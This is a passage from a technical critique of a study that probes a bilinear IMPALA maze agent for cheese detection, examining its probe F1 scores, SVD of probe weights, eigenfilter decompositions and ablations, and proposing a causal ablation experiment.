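or 66.7%. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that this is the best strategy for a classifier with no information: its expected F1 is highest when it labels every case positive. If it outputs "cheese" for only a share q of the mazes, chosen without regard to what is in them, its precision is still 0.5 and its recall is q, so F1 = q/(q + 0.5). That gives 50% for a coin flip and 0% for a probe that never outputs "cheese".

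All the scores for the gated convolutions are therefore compatible with uninformative probes. Such probes would score 59.28, 42.75 and 40.12 by outputting "cheese" for about 73%, 37% and 34% of the mazes. So there is no reason to think that the gated convolution that scored 59.28 contains more information about the cheese than the one that scored 0.00.

Two probes have the same score of 69.07, slightly above 66.7, which would be a strange coincidence if both were partly successful. The paper doesn't describe a test set, but a probe that always outputs "cheese" would get this score on 800 mazes, a fifth of the data, if 422 of them had cheese: 2 × 422 / (422 + 800) = 0.6907. On the same 800 mazes, a probe that made a single error would score 99.88, which also recurs in the results. If this reconstruction is right, both probes that scored 69.07 were useless, and those that scored 99.88 each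 got one maze wrong.

The fully connected layer's F1 of 68.36 for the "cheese" class is harder to judge. A probe that always outputs "cheese" would score about that much, but so would one with precision and recall both at 0.68, which would be right about 68% of the time. Macro F1, which Bush and colleagues used for their Sokoban agent, would have distinguished them. On balanced data, it is 33.3% for a probe that always gives the same answer and 68% for the second probe.

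The probe on the logits scores 81.20, which is too high for an uninformative probe. Since the logits determine the action probabilities, this score means that Bimpala tends to act differently in the two sets of mazes, as expected of an agent that looks for cheese.

### Where the network first detects the cheese

Probing every layer can help locate a computation. If a feature is unreadable in one layer and readable in the next, something between them made it accessible. Here the probe on the first convolution already makes at most a handful of errors, so the probes show no such change between layers.

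The first convolution may not have contributed anything either. Oozeer and colleagues label the gated convolutions as gated and this one simply as a convolution, which suggests that it is linear. In that case its activations are h = Cx + c, where x is the list of pixel values, C holds the filter weights and c the offsets. A linear probe on h then computes

w·h + b = (Cᵀw)·x + (w·c + b)

and this is itself a linear probe on the pixels, with weights Cᵀw. For every probe on the first convolution there is a probe on the raw image with identical outputs, and therefore an identical score of 99.88. Oozeer and colleagues report no probe on the raw image, but by this argument one could do just as well. The near-perfect scores are then no evidence that training taught the network to detect cheese.

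They don't report results for an untrained network either. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, trained linear probes for object positions, scores and other facts in 22 Atari games. Always guessing the most common value gave a mean F1 of 0.14, an untrained convolutional network gave 0.44, and the best network trained without labels gave 0.68. The untrained network therefore had more than half of the best network's advantage over guessing. Those probes had to choose among up to 256 values. Detecting cheese on one square is much easier, so an untrained Bimpala would probably score far above 0.44.

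### What the skip connections carry

The sharpest contrast in the results is inside the residual blocks. A block computes

y = x + g(x)

where x is its input, g(x) is the output of its gated convolution, and the skip connection supplies the x in the sum. Probes on y are almost perfect, while probes on g(x) do no better than an uninformative probe could. The most natural explanation is that the information about the cheese bypasses the gated convolution. For instance, suppose one activation in x is 1 with cheese and 0 without, and g(x) adds an unrelated number between −0.2 and 0.2. A probe on g(x) learns nothing about the cheese, but a probe on y can put its threshold at 0.5 and never make a mistake.

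Alain and Bengio found a more extreme case when they gave a 128-layer network a skip connection around its first half. The network trained successfully, but they found with probes that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers. Bimpala's gated convolutions aren't necessarily idle, since they may compute things the cheese probe doesn't detect, such as which corridors are open. Skip connections explain only how the cheese information gets past the blocks. The convolution and max pooling at the start of each sequence have no skip connection around them, so those layers preserve the information themselves.

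This explanation assumes that the low scores reflect the activations and not poorly fitted probes, but the scores after the third sequence give reason to doubt that. In the usual IMPALA design, the logits are a linear function of the fully connected layer's output. By the same algebra as for the pixels, any probe on the logits has an exact equivalent on the fully connected layer, so the best probe on that layer should score at least as well as the one on the logits. But the trained probe on the fully connected layer scores 68.36, while the one on the logits scores 81.20. If Bimpala follows the usual design, the probe on the fully connected layer missed linearly accessible information, and the probes on the gated convolutions may have too.

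Overfitting could be the cause. If the agent uses the standard IMPALA sizes, each block in the first sequence outputs 16 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, or 16,384 activations, about four times the number of mazes. A probe with that many weights can fit accidental patterns in its training data and might miss a weak signal in the gated convolutions, even though it still finds the strong one in the block outputs. Alain and Bengio warn about overfitting in large layers and suggest, among other remedies, training the probe on a fixed random subset of the activations.

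A better test would need no new probes. Because the probe on the block's output is linear, its score splits exactly into two parts (plus the offset):

w·y = w·x + w·g(x)

The first part comes from the skip connection and the second from the gated convolution. If the second part is about the same with and without cheese, the skip connection carries everything this probe uses. Oozeer and colleagues don't report this split, but they could have computed it from just the activations and probe weights they already had.

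### Cheese on this square or cheese anywhere

The mazes without cheese at (8, 14) have no cheese at all, so a probe that responds to cheese anywhere would score as well as one that responds only to cheese on that square. The title of the results table calls these "position probes", but the data can't show that they detect a position. Adding mazes with the cheese on other squares would fix this. It would also bring the data closer to normal play, because every ordinary Maze level contains exactly one piece of cheese. The agent presumably never saw a maze without cheese in training, so these mazes may produce unusual activations in the later layers that make the probe's task easier.

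The two sets may also differ in maze size, which varies in Procgen. Only a sufficiently large maze has a square at (8, 14), so if the mazes without cheese included smaller ones, a probe could get many answers right from the size of the maze. Oozeer and colleagues don't state whether they matched the sizes. A matched design would use each maze twice, once with the cheese at (8, 14) and once with it elsewhere.

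They also probed only one square. A convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so the early layers should respond similarly to cheese on other squares. The fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, so its probe scores could be quite different for another square. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one architecture, though they expect bilinear layers would work in others.

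The probe can still serve its main purpose, as a starting point for the weight analysis. It has one weight for every channel at every position, and the next step was to use singular value decomposition to separate the channel and position components.

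## Splitting a probe's weights into channels and positions with singular value decomposition

A linear probe on one of Bimpala's convolutional layers can have thousands of weights. Oozeer and colleagues wanted to know which mixes of channels the cheese probe uses, so they could look for the part of the network that produces them. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each one column times one row. They needed 16 of these simple matrices to account for 90% of the probe, whereas one would have been enough if a single mix of channels marked the cheese.

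### From a list of weights to a sum of components

Take a layer with C channels and P positions, where P is the grid's width times its height. Arrange the probe's weights in a matrix W with one row per channel and one column per position, and arrange the activations in a matrix H of the same shape. The probe's score is then

z = Σ W_cp H_cp + b

where the sum runs over all channels c and positions p. SVD rewrites the weights as

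W = σ₁s₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂s₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each sᵢ is a list of C numbers, one per channel, and is called a singular channel direction. Each vᵢ is a list of P numbers, one per position, and can be drawn as a map of the grid. The singular value σᵢ is the size of the component. The sᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the vᵢ. The singular values are positive and sorted from largest to smallest, and their number is at most the smaller of C and P.

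Putting this into the formula for the score gives

z = Σ σᵢ (sᵢᵀ H vᵢ) + b

so each component works in two steps. It mixes the channels into a single grid using the weights in sᵢ, then adds up that grid's positions using the weights in vᵢ. Flipping the signs of sᵢ and vᵢ together changes nothing, so the sign of a singular channel direction has no meaning on its own.

To find the components by hand, multiply W by its own transpose. Because the vᵢ are at right angles to each other, the cross terms vanish and

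WWᵀ = σ₁²s₁s₁ᵀ + σ₂²s₂s₂ᵀ + …

The sᵢ are therefore the eigenvectors of WWᵀ (the directions that this matrix stretches without turning), and the σᵢ² are the eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches them. The spatial maps are then vᵢ = Wᵀsᵢ/σᵢ.

Suppose a layer has two channels and three positions, and the probe's weights are

W = [[4, 0, 0], [2, 0, 0]]

Then WWᵀ = [[16, 8], [8, 4]], which has eigenvalues 20 and 0. The single nonzero eigenvalue gives one component, with σ₁ = √20 ≈ 4.47, s₁ = (2, 1)/√5 ≈ (0.894, 0.447) and v₁ = (1, 0, 0). The probe uses only the first position, where it weights channel 1 twice as heavily as channel 2. If the activations there are 1 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.894 × 1 + 0.447 × 0.5 = 1.118, and multiplying by σ₁ gives 5. The original weights give the same result, 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5.

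Now take

W = [[3, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]]

This probe reads channel 1 at the first position and channel 2 at the second. A single mix of channels with a single map can't do that, so there are two components, with σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 1. The squared weights in a matrix add up to the same total as its squared singular values, here 9 + 1 = 10, so the first component holds 90% of the squared weight and the second holds 10%. Keeping only the first k components gives the k-component approximation to W with the smallest sum of squared differences between weights.

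### Why the cheese probe has more than one component

For the probe that detects cheese at position (8, 14), Oozeer and colleagues report that the top component explains 30% of the variance and that reaching 90% takes 16 components. "Variance" here presumably means squared weight, as in the examples, not how much the activations vary.

The paper doesn't state which layer's probe this is or how many channels the layer has, but it must have more than 16. With 16 channels there could be at most 16 components, and the largest 15 would hold at least 15/16 of the squared weight, or 93.75%, so the sixteenth would not be needed. The usual IMPALA network has 16 channels in its first sequence and 32 in the other two, so either the probe was on a later sequence or Bimpala is wider than usual.

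With 32 channels and the squared weight spread evenly across components, each would hold about 3%, and 29 would be needed to reach 90%. A matrix of random numbers is less even, but random-matrix theory predicts that its largest component would hold only about 6% for 32 channels on a 16 × 16 grid, or 9% on an 8 × 8 grid. The cheese probe's top component holds 30%, well above either figure. The other 15 components needed to reach 90% still hold at least 60% between them, an average of 4% each.

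Some researchers deliberately build probes with a single component. In *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*, Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017) predicted the responses of neurons in the visual system from the channels of a convolutional network. They forced each neuron's weights to be one spatial mask times one list of channel weights, reasoning that neurons of the same type do the same computation at different places. For 32 channels on a 16 × 16 grid, this cuts the number of weights from 8,192 to 32 + 256 = 288. In a test on 1,000 simulated neurons, a readout with a free weight for every channel and position did much worse when there were few training examples. The simulated neurons did have this single-component structure, but a cheese probe might not, for at least three reasons.

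The agent may detect cheese in several ways, but several cheese channels produce more than one component only if their spatial patterns differ. Eleven channels that respond in the same pattern and in fixed proportions make one component, whether the pattern is a single spot or a blurred patch. Convolutions and pooling make different patterns likely because they spread the effect of the cheese over neighbouring positions, and one channel may respond at the cheese's left edge while another responds at its centre.

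If there are several detectors, the components needn't match them. Suppose one detector reads channel 1 at the first position with weight 5, and another reads channels 1 and 2 at the second position with weights 3 and 4:

W = [[5, 3], [0, 4]]

Here WWᵀ = [[34, 12], [12, 16]], with eigenvalues 40 and 10. The top component holds 80% of the squared weight, and its channel direction is (2, 1)/√5, which is parallel to the sum of the two detectors, (5, 0) + (3, 4) = (8, 4). The other component's channel direction is parallel to their difference, (2, −4). Neither component is one of the detectors, because singular channel directions have to be at right angles to each other and the detectors aren't.

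The probe may also use parts of the maze where there is no cheese. Subtracting a channel's overall activation could make the cheese stand out better, and any accidental difference between the two sets of mazes, such as their size, would leave weights far from (8, 14). Plotting the maps vᵢ would help, because a map concentrated around the cheese suggests a detector, while one spread over the whole grid suggests something else. The paper shows the singular values but not the maps.

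Finally, many of the weights may be arbitrary. The data consisted of 4,000 mazes, but a probe on a layer with 32 channels and a 16 × 16 grid has 8,192 weights. At least 4,192 independent directions in the space of weights therefore have no effect on the scores of those mazes, and the weights along those directions depend on how the probe was initialised and regularised. Gradient descent leaves them at zero if it starts there, and ridge regression also sets them to zero. If they start at random values and there is no penalty, the random values remain and SVD includes them in its components.

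An 8 × 8 grid would have only 2,048 weights, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. In the second and third sequences, the probes on the initial convolutions, the max pooling and the block outputs all have perfect F1 scores, and when one boundary separates two classes perfectly, many others usually do too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a study of language models, point out that when the classes are separable and there are fewer examples than dimensions, a logistic probe tends towards the boundary with the widest margin as its penalty shrinks to zero. The examples closest to that boundary determine its position. For the cheese probe, these would be a limited number of mazes, and details of their walls could end up in the weights.

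Training the same probe several times, on different mazes and from different starting weights, would show which components recur. This takes little compute, but *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition* reports no such repeats, so it is hard to say how many of the 16 components reflect the agent rather than the probe's training mazes or starting weights.

### Large weights in the wrong places

The component sizes also depend on the units of the activations. Suppose a researcher divides the second channel's activations by nine and multiplies its weights by nine. The probe's predictions stay the same, but the matrix [[3, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]] becomes [[3, 0, 0], [0, 9, 0]], and the component that held 10% of the squared weight now holds 90%. A channel's scale is partly arbitrary, because one can usually multiply the channel by a constant inside the network and divide the next layer's weights for it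 by the same constant without changing the agent's behavior.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show the same effect in image classifiers, where researchers use the weights of linear classifiers as directions for concepts such as "band-aid". In a two-dimensional toy example, they multiplied the feature containing the concept by 1,000. The linear classifier's weight on that feature shrank in proportion, which turned its weight vector away from the concept. They note that normalising the features would fix this, but that people who compute such directions commonly skip that step.

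Rescaling channels can't change the number of components, though. It multiplies each row of W by a constant, and a matrix that is one column times one row keeps that form. The units may well have affected the 30% and the 16, but they can't have turned a true one-component probe into one with many.

A related problem is that a large weight has little effect if the activation it multiplies hardly varies. Suppose that in the example with weights 3 and 1, the two activations vary independently across mazes, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. They contribute variances of (3 × 0.1)² = 0.09 and (1 × 2)² = 4 to the score. The component with 90% of the squared weight then accounts for about 2% of the score's variance.

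Standardising the activations deals with both problems. The researcher subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation before fitting the probe, so all weights are in the same units. For a probe that already exists, a quick substitute is to multiply each row of W by its channel's standard deviation before taking the SVD. In the example this turns the weights into 0.3 and 2, with 2% and 98% of the squared weight. Refitting is better if the probe has a penalty on large weights, because the penalty falls hardest on channels with small activations. This is why Klindt and colleagues fixed the variance of each channel before their readout. Using one standard deviation per channel is safer than using one for every channel at every position, which can break up a component. For example, doubling one weight in [[1, 1], [1, 1]] takes the matrix from one component to two.

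One could also measure how much each component contributes to the score instead of examining its weights. Component i adds σᵢ(sᵢᵀHvᵢ) to the score, and its share of the gap between the two classes is the average of this term over mazes with cheese minus its average over mazes without. The shares add up to the whole gap, and they don't depend on arbitrary weights that no maze activates.

Even after standardising, a probe can put large weights on channels that contain nothing about the feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. If one channel measures a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and another measures only the disturbance, x₂ = d, the best classifier uses x₁ − x₂ to cancel the disturbance. Its weights, (1, −1), are equally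 large, although only x₁ contains the signal. The "goal" probe in the earlier two-channel example likewise subtracted a channel that was high only at walls.

A channel with no class signal of its own can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the averages of the two classes differ by 3 in channel 1 and not at all in channel 2. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, channel 2 alone has a correlation of 0.04, and the weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92. Someone who used the weights to locate the signal would therefore pick the wrong channel.

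Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern, which describes how the activations change along with the feature. For a single probe, it is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, the total variance of channel 1 is 1.02 + 2.25 = 3.27 once the difference between the classes is included. Multiplying gives

(3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

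and the empty channel drops out. For a feature with two classes, Pahde and colleagues estimate the pattern directly as the difference between the two class averages. They inserted artificial concepts into images, so that they knew the true direction, and compared both methods in all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier. The difference of averages was closer to the true direction in every layer on all three datasets, while the classifier's weights separated the classes better.

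For the cheese probe, this would mean averaging the activations over mazes with cheese, subtracting the average over mazes without it, and taking the SVD of the difference. That SVD describes how the cheese changes the layer's activations, while the SVD of the weights describes what the probe reads. The SVD of the weights suits Oozeer and colleagues' purpose of using the singular channel directions as targets when decomposing the layer before the probe, but it is a poorer guide to editing the agent. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from a classifier's to the difference of averages, for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for changing the model's behaviour was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was.

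### Scoring a frozen probe on its top directions

We can test how many components a probe needs by removing the smaller ones and scoring the probe again, which is more direct than counting squared weight, a method that can't reveal this number. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that cut an image into patches and compute a list of features for each patch. Its linear probes predict how far away the objects in each patch are, and are scored by the share of predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

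The weight matrix here has one row per possible output (a range of distances) and one column per feature. The same weights apply to every patch, so the SVD separates outputs from features and there are no spatial maps. Zhou and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train the probe, then freeze it.
2. Take the SVD of its weights and keep the top k feature directions as the columns of a matrix V_k.
3. Replace the features Z with their projection ZV_kV_kᵀ, which keeps only the part of them that lies along those k directions.
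4. Score the frozen probe on the projected features.
5. Repeat with k random directions, and with the part of the features that the projection removed.

The three networks compared differ in their training. MAE learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, DINOv2 learns to give matching descriptions of different views of it, and iBOT combines the two ideas. The full probes scored 0.603 on MAE, 0.820 on iBOT and 0.916 on DINOv2. With k = 32, the probe on MAE reached over 98% of its full score, while the probe on DINOv2 needed at least 64 directions. Both controls stayed below 0.18.

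The controls are weaker tests than they look. Projecting the features onto the top k directions and applying the frozen probe is algebraically the same as keeping only the top k components of the probe. The control that uses the leftover features therefore tests only the smallest components of the weights, and a low score is almost certain. A low score shows that this probe made little use of those features, but a new probe might still find the distances in them, as Jiang found after removing probe directions from small sequence models. The random control is also easy to beat, because the probe reads about 4,000 features across four layers, and 32 random directions preserve less than 1% of an average direction.

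MAE needs the fewest components of the three networks, but its probe performs much worse than the other two. Zhou and colleagues suggest that only coarse information about distance is linearly decodable from MAE, and that coarse information takes few directions to express. The number of components can therefore reflect how much detail a probe captures, and a low number may indicate a poor probe. The cheese probe is different because it makes a single yes-or-no classification, which requires no fine detail.

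Their most useful result for that probe is that only its leading directions were repeatable. They trained each probe from three random starting points and compared the top k directions. Up to k = 16 the directions agreed closely (a similarity above 0.93 for DINOv2), but from k = 64 on they agreed poorly. So the leading components reflected the network and the data, while the later ones depended largely on the random starting point.

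A researcher could apply the same procedure to Bimpala by scoring the cheese probe on new mazes with only its top component, then adding the others back one at a time. They should replace the missing components with their average contributions, because setting them to zero would shift the score by a constant and the probe's threshold would no longer fit. If one component still detected the cheese almost perfectly, the figure of 16 would describe the fitted weights but reveal little about the agent.

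### Factoring the probes of a whole board

SVD finds the best low-rank approximation to a single matrix without using what the rows and columns represent. With probes for many squares, a researcher can build in more structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) study the Othello network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves. Ordinary linear probes for its board use a separate direction for each combination of 64 squares and 3 states (mine, yours or empty). That makes 192 directions of 512 weights each, or 98,304 weights in total. These probes don't encode any relationship between "mine on D4" and "mine on D5".

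A tensor product probe makes them share parts. It has a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state, and a linear map M that turns the network's activations h into a small matrix B. The score for state c on square s is

z = r_sᵀ B f_c, with B = M(h)

With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, B has 52 × 2 entries. The probe has 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 weights, about 58% of the original number, and still reaches 99% accuracy. Two numbers are enough for three states because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the probabilities, so only two differences matter.

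Lee and colleagues tested whether the 192 directions were simply compressible. They truncated the SVD of the ordinary probes to 80 components, which takes about as many weights as the tensor product probe, and accuracy was only 85%. They needed 120 components to reach 99%. They conclude that their probe captures structure beyond low rank. However, the comparison somewhat favors the tensor product probe, because they trained it for accuracy at its reduced size but cut the ordinary probes down afterwards without retraining. Truncated SVD keeps the weights as close as possible to the originals, but this doesn't necessarily preserve the predictions. A probe trained from the start with 80 components would have been a better comparison.

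They then tested the factored probe by intervention. To change the state of a square from c to c′, they computed the change r_s(f_c′ − f_c)ᵀ in B, used the pseudo-inverse of M (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none) to convert it into a change in the activations, and added that at every layer. On 1,000 test positions, the network's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board with almost no errors, even after edits to several squares at once. This is good evidence that the network uses these directions, but it doesn't favour the factored probe, because adding the ordinary probes' directions worked about as well. The researchers also tried strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 for each test position, which makes it easier for any method to succeed.

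The square vectors show evidence of shared structure. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belong to squares that touch it on the board, although the probe was never given the board's layout. The number of rows and columns between two squares predicts the similarity of their vectors with an R² of 0.54. Part of this relationship comes from the game and the form of the probe. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and state, R² was still 0.24. With randomly coloured boards, it was 0.03.

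Lee and colleagues note that the factors aren't unique, since a change to M can cancel a change to the square vectors. With 64 numbers per square, the probe is only another way of writing the ordinary probes. They don't claim that the network stores squares and states separately.

A convolutional agent would allow a simpler version of the same idea, because it applies the same filters at every square. One could train cheese probes for many squares and require them to share their singular channel directions, with only the spatial maps moving from square to square. If the shared probes worked as well as separate ones, their channel directions would mark cheese wherever it was. Oozeer and colleagues' probe covers only the square (8, 14), so its top channel direction could just as well be one that helps only at that square.

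## Tracing the probe back into the network's weights, and what the ablations show

Oozeer and colleagues identified which mixes of channels their cheese probe reads, then used the weights of a gated convolution to work out which input patterns produce the top mix. They found two filters that together respond to the cheese. In separate ablations, they removed large parts of Bimpala and checked whether it could still solve mazes. None of these ablations removed the direction the probe reads, so the study doesn't show that the agent uses that direction.

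### From two filters to a sum of squares

A gated convolution computes each output channel with two filters. Take one position, and write the patch of input under the filters as a single list of numbers x. With 3 × 3 filters and 32 input channels, x has 288 numbers. The two filters are lists a and b of the same length. Leaving out offsets, the channel's output at that position is

(a·x)(b·x) = xᵀ(abᵀ)x

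The matrix abᵀ has one entry for each pair of inputs, and the entry aᵢbⱼ is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the sum aᵢbⱼ + aⱼbᵢ affects the output, and we can divide it equally between the two entries:

B = (abᵀ + baᵀ)/2

The output is still xᵀBx for every x, but B is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to each other. For example, if a = (3, 0) and b = (3, 4), the output is 3x₁(3x₁ + 4x₂) = 9x₁² + 12x₁x₂, and B = [[9, 6], [6, 0]].

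The probe reads mixes of channels, not single ones. Let s be a singular channel direction, with weight s_c on channel c. The mix is then also a quadratic form:

Σ s_c xᵀB_c x = xᵀQx, with Q = Σ s_c B_c

Writing Q in terms of its eigenvalues λₖ and eigenvectors fₖ gives

xᵀQx = Σ λₖ(fₖ·x)²

Each fₖ, which Oozeer and colleagues call an eigenfilter, has the shape of an ordinary filter and applies at every position. There are no cross terms, so each eigenfilter contributes separately to the mix. In the example, the eigenvalues are 12 and −3, and the output is 12(2x₁ + x₂)²/5 − 3(x₁ − 2x₂)²/5. Multiplying this out gives 9x₁² + 12x₁x₂ again.

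To compare eigenfilters from different components of the probe, Oozeer and colleagues multiply each eigenvalue by its component's singular value. The resulting importance, σⱼλⱼₖ, can be positive or negative, but the sign of a singular channel direction is arbitrary, and reversing it reverses the sign of every eigenvalue. An eigenfilter with positive importance raises the probe's score only where the component's spatial map is positive, so a researcher needs to fix that direction's sign first, for instance by making the map positive at the cheese.

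Pearce and colleagues, including Rigg, had already developed this decomposition for fully connected layers, where x is the layer's whole input. They handled offsets by appending a constant 1 to x. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they decomposed the layer for each digit's output score. For the digit 5, the strongest positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top and to the bottom segment. The negative ones responded to signs of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. Each digit had 512 eigenvectors, but keeping only a handful reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

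They also made faint masks from the eigenvectors for the digit 3 and added them to test images. These masks lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and they more often made the classifier output "3". This is decent evidence that the eigenvectors describe something the classifier uses. Oozeer and colleagues report no comparable test of the cheese eigenfilters.

### Two filters that pick out the cheese

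For the probe's top singular channel direction, Oozeer and colleagues plotted the strongest positive and negative eigenfilters on pairs of mazes with and without the cheese. The positive eigenfilter responds to various patterns in the maze, but most strongly to the cheese. The negative eigenfilter cancels much of the response to the other patterns and leaves the response to the cheese.

Suppose, for illustration, that the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Suppose also that both filters respond with 2 at a wall corner, while at the cheese the positive filter responds with 3 and the negative one with 0.5. The corner then contributes 2² − 2² = 0, and the cheese contributes 3² − 0.5² = 8.75. The two filters together can therefore be specific to cheese even if neither is on its own.

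This is a plausible account of how a layer could build a cheese detector, but the evidence is a figure with example mazes. The paper doesn't report how often the pair singles out the cheese in new mazes or how much of the probe's score it explains. The top component holds only 30% of the probe's squared weight, and the pair supplies only part of that component's input.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the probe scores. It shows eigenfilters from the second gated convolution, but probes on the outputs of all the gated convolutions inside the residual blocks did no better than uninformative ones. If a linear combination of a layer's output channels singles out the cheese, a linear probe on those channels should find it. The researchers may have fitted those probes badly, or the remaining eigenfilters, which the figure leaves out, may obscure the top pair. In either case, the eigenfilters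 explain only the convolution's share of the block's output.

### What the agent can do without

Oozeer and colleagues ran each set of ablations on the same 20 mazes and stopped the agent after 200 steps. For the convolutions, they decomposed each output channel separately, rather than the combinations of channels that the probe reads, and kept only the top k eigenfilters. For the actions, they decomposed the final fully connected layer with respect to each action's score.

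| Part of the network | What they kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final gated convolution | Nothing | Solves mazes but takes more steps |
| Final gated convolution | Two eigenfilters per channel | Full performance |
| All convolutional layers | Nothing | Fails and reaches the step limit |
| All convolutional layers | One eigenfilter per channel | Solves mazes with some wrong moves |
| All convolutional layers | Two eigenfilters per channel | Full performance |
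| Action scores | One eigenvector per action | Success rate near 100% |

(The paper prints k = 1 for both the third and the fourth row, but the third must be k = 0, since all convolutions are removed there.)

The results with two eigenfilters look like evidence that the agent needs only a small part of each layer. In fact, keeping two eigenfilters per channel removes nothing. A single channel's matrix is B = (abᵀ + baᵀ)/2, and for any vector z

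Bz = (a(b·z) + b(a·z))/2

If z is at right angles to both a and b, this is zero. All other eigenvectors must therefore lie in the plane of a and b, which has room for only two. With â and b̂ for the filters scaled to length one, they are â + b̂ and â − b̂, and their eigenvalues are

(a·b + |a||b|)/2 and (a·b − |a||b|)/2

The first eigenvalue is never negative, and the second is never positive. In the example, a·b = 9 and |a||b| = 3 × 5 = 15, which gives 12 and −3 as before. Offsets don't change this, because adding a constant 1 to x only makes a and b one entry longer. So two eigenfilters reproduce the channel completely, which guaranteed the agent's full performance. That result confirms at most that the decomposition was implemented correctly. Oozeer and colleagues come close to this point in a caption, where they remark that the two eigenfilters must work together but that this reveals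 nothing more granular.

The same algebra weakens their case for the singular channel directions. They found many nonzero eigenvalues for the top singular direction but only two for each single channel, and concluded that single channels are an uninformative basis. But a mix of 32 channels can have up to 64 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the mixing weights. A random mix would probably have many too, so it would be better to compare the singular direction with random mixes.

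The other four results are informative. The agent still functions without the final gated convolution, which isn't surprising because the skip connection still passes the block's input on unchanged. But the agent takes extra steps, which suggests that this layer improves its choices without being essential to them.

The result of removing all the eigenfilters is harder to interpret. Only gated convolutions have eigenfilters, so the ablation presumably left the plain convolutions and skip connections in place. The cheese's position could still have reached the last layers, and the agent may have failed because it lacked other information, such as which corridors lead where. It may also have failed because the later layers received activations unlike those in training. Probe scores for the ablated network would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report any.

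With one eigenfilter per channel, a channel's output is λ(f·x)², which never changes sign. In the example, the full channel gives 9 − 12 = −3 for x = (1, −1), while its larger eigenfilter alone gives 12/5 = 2.4. If a and b are at right angles, the two eigenvalues are equal in size, and dropping one discards half of the squared weight. The agent still solved its mazes with every channel reduced to one eigenfilter, so it tolerates a good deal of distortion.

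Keeping one eigenvector per action is a much larger cut. Each action's score combines all the outputs of the gated fully connected layer. If that layer has 256 outputs, as in the usual IMPALA network, the quadratic form for each action can have up to 512 nonzero eigenvalues. Oozeer and colleagues found a dense spectrum with one very large positive eigenvalue, and keeping only its eigenvector for each action was enough. This is their best evidence that a small part of the weights drives behaviour, and it resembles the result for handwritten digits. But they didn't examine whether these eigenvectors respond to the cheese.

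All of these results are rough because each is based on 20 mazes. An agent that solves 86% of mazes has about a 5% chance of solving 20 out of 20. Success within 200 steps is also a lenient measure, since a mouse that doesn't know where the cheese is may still come across it.

### The claim of causal relevance

In their introduction, Oozeer and colleagues list the "causal relevance of linear probes in intermediate layers" among their results, but their ablations don't support this. The researchers removed eigenfilters of single channels or eigenvectors of action scores, and never used the cheese probe to choose what to remove. The eigenfilters for the probe's top direction link the convolution's weights to what the probe reads, but showing that the agent uses this information would require linking it to the agent's actions.

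Even a near-perfect probe score doesn't show that a network uses the property being probed. Elazar and colleagues compared six linguistic properties in BERT and found no correlation between how well a probe could predict a property and how much removing it harmed word prediction, though six properties is a small sample.

The weights alone could have provided a first check. If no nonlinear step lies between the last residual block and the gated fully connected layer, a researcher could measure the overlap between that block's cheese probe and the action eigenvectors. A probe direction at right angles to every action eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue could not affect the action scores. A large overlap would suggest an effect but not prove one, because the activations may hardly vary along the shared direction.

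### The missing experiment

A direct test would remove the probe's direction while the agent plays:

1. Choose the output of a residual block. Everything that the later layers receive passes through it, so the cheese's position can't bypass the edit.
2. Train the probe on matched mazes, with the cheese at (8, 14) or on another square.
3. At every step of an episode, replace the activations h with h′ = h − ((h − h̄)·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is the probe direction scaled to length one and h̄ is the average activation. This holds the probe's score at its average.
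4. Fit a new probe to the edited activations. If it still finds the cheese, remove more directions until no linear probe can.
5. Record how often the mouse takes the branch towards the cheese at squares where the path divides, and how often it walks into walls.

If the agent uses the information that the probe decodes, ablating that information should make it choose the wrong branch more often but leave it able to move competently through corridors. If the agent also starts walking into walls, the ablation has caused more general damage.

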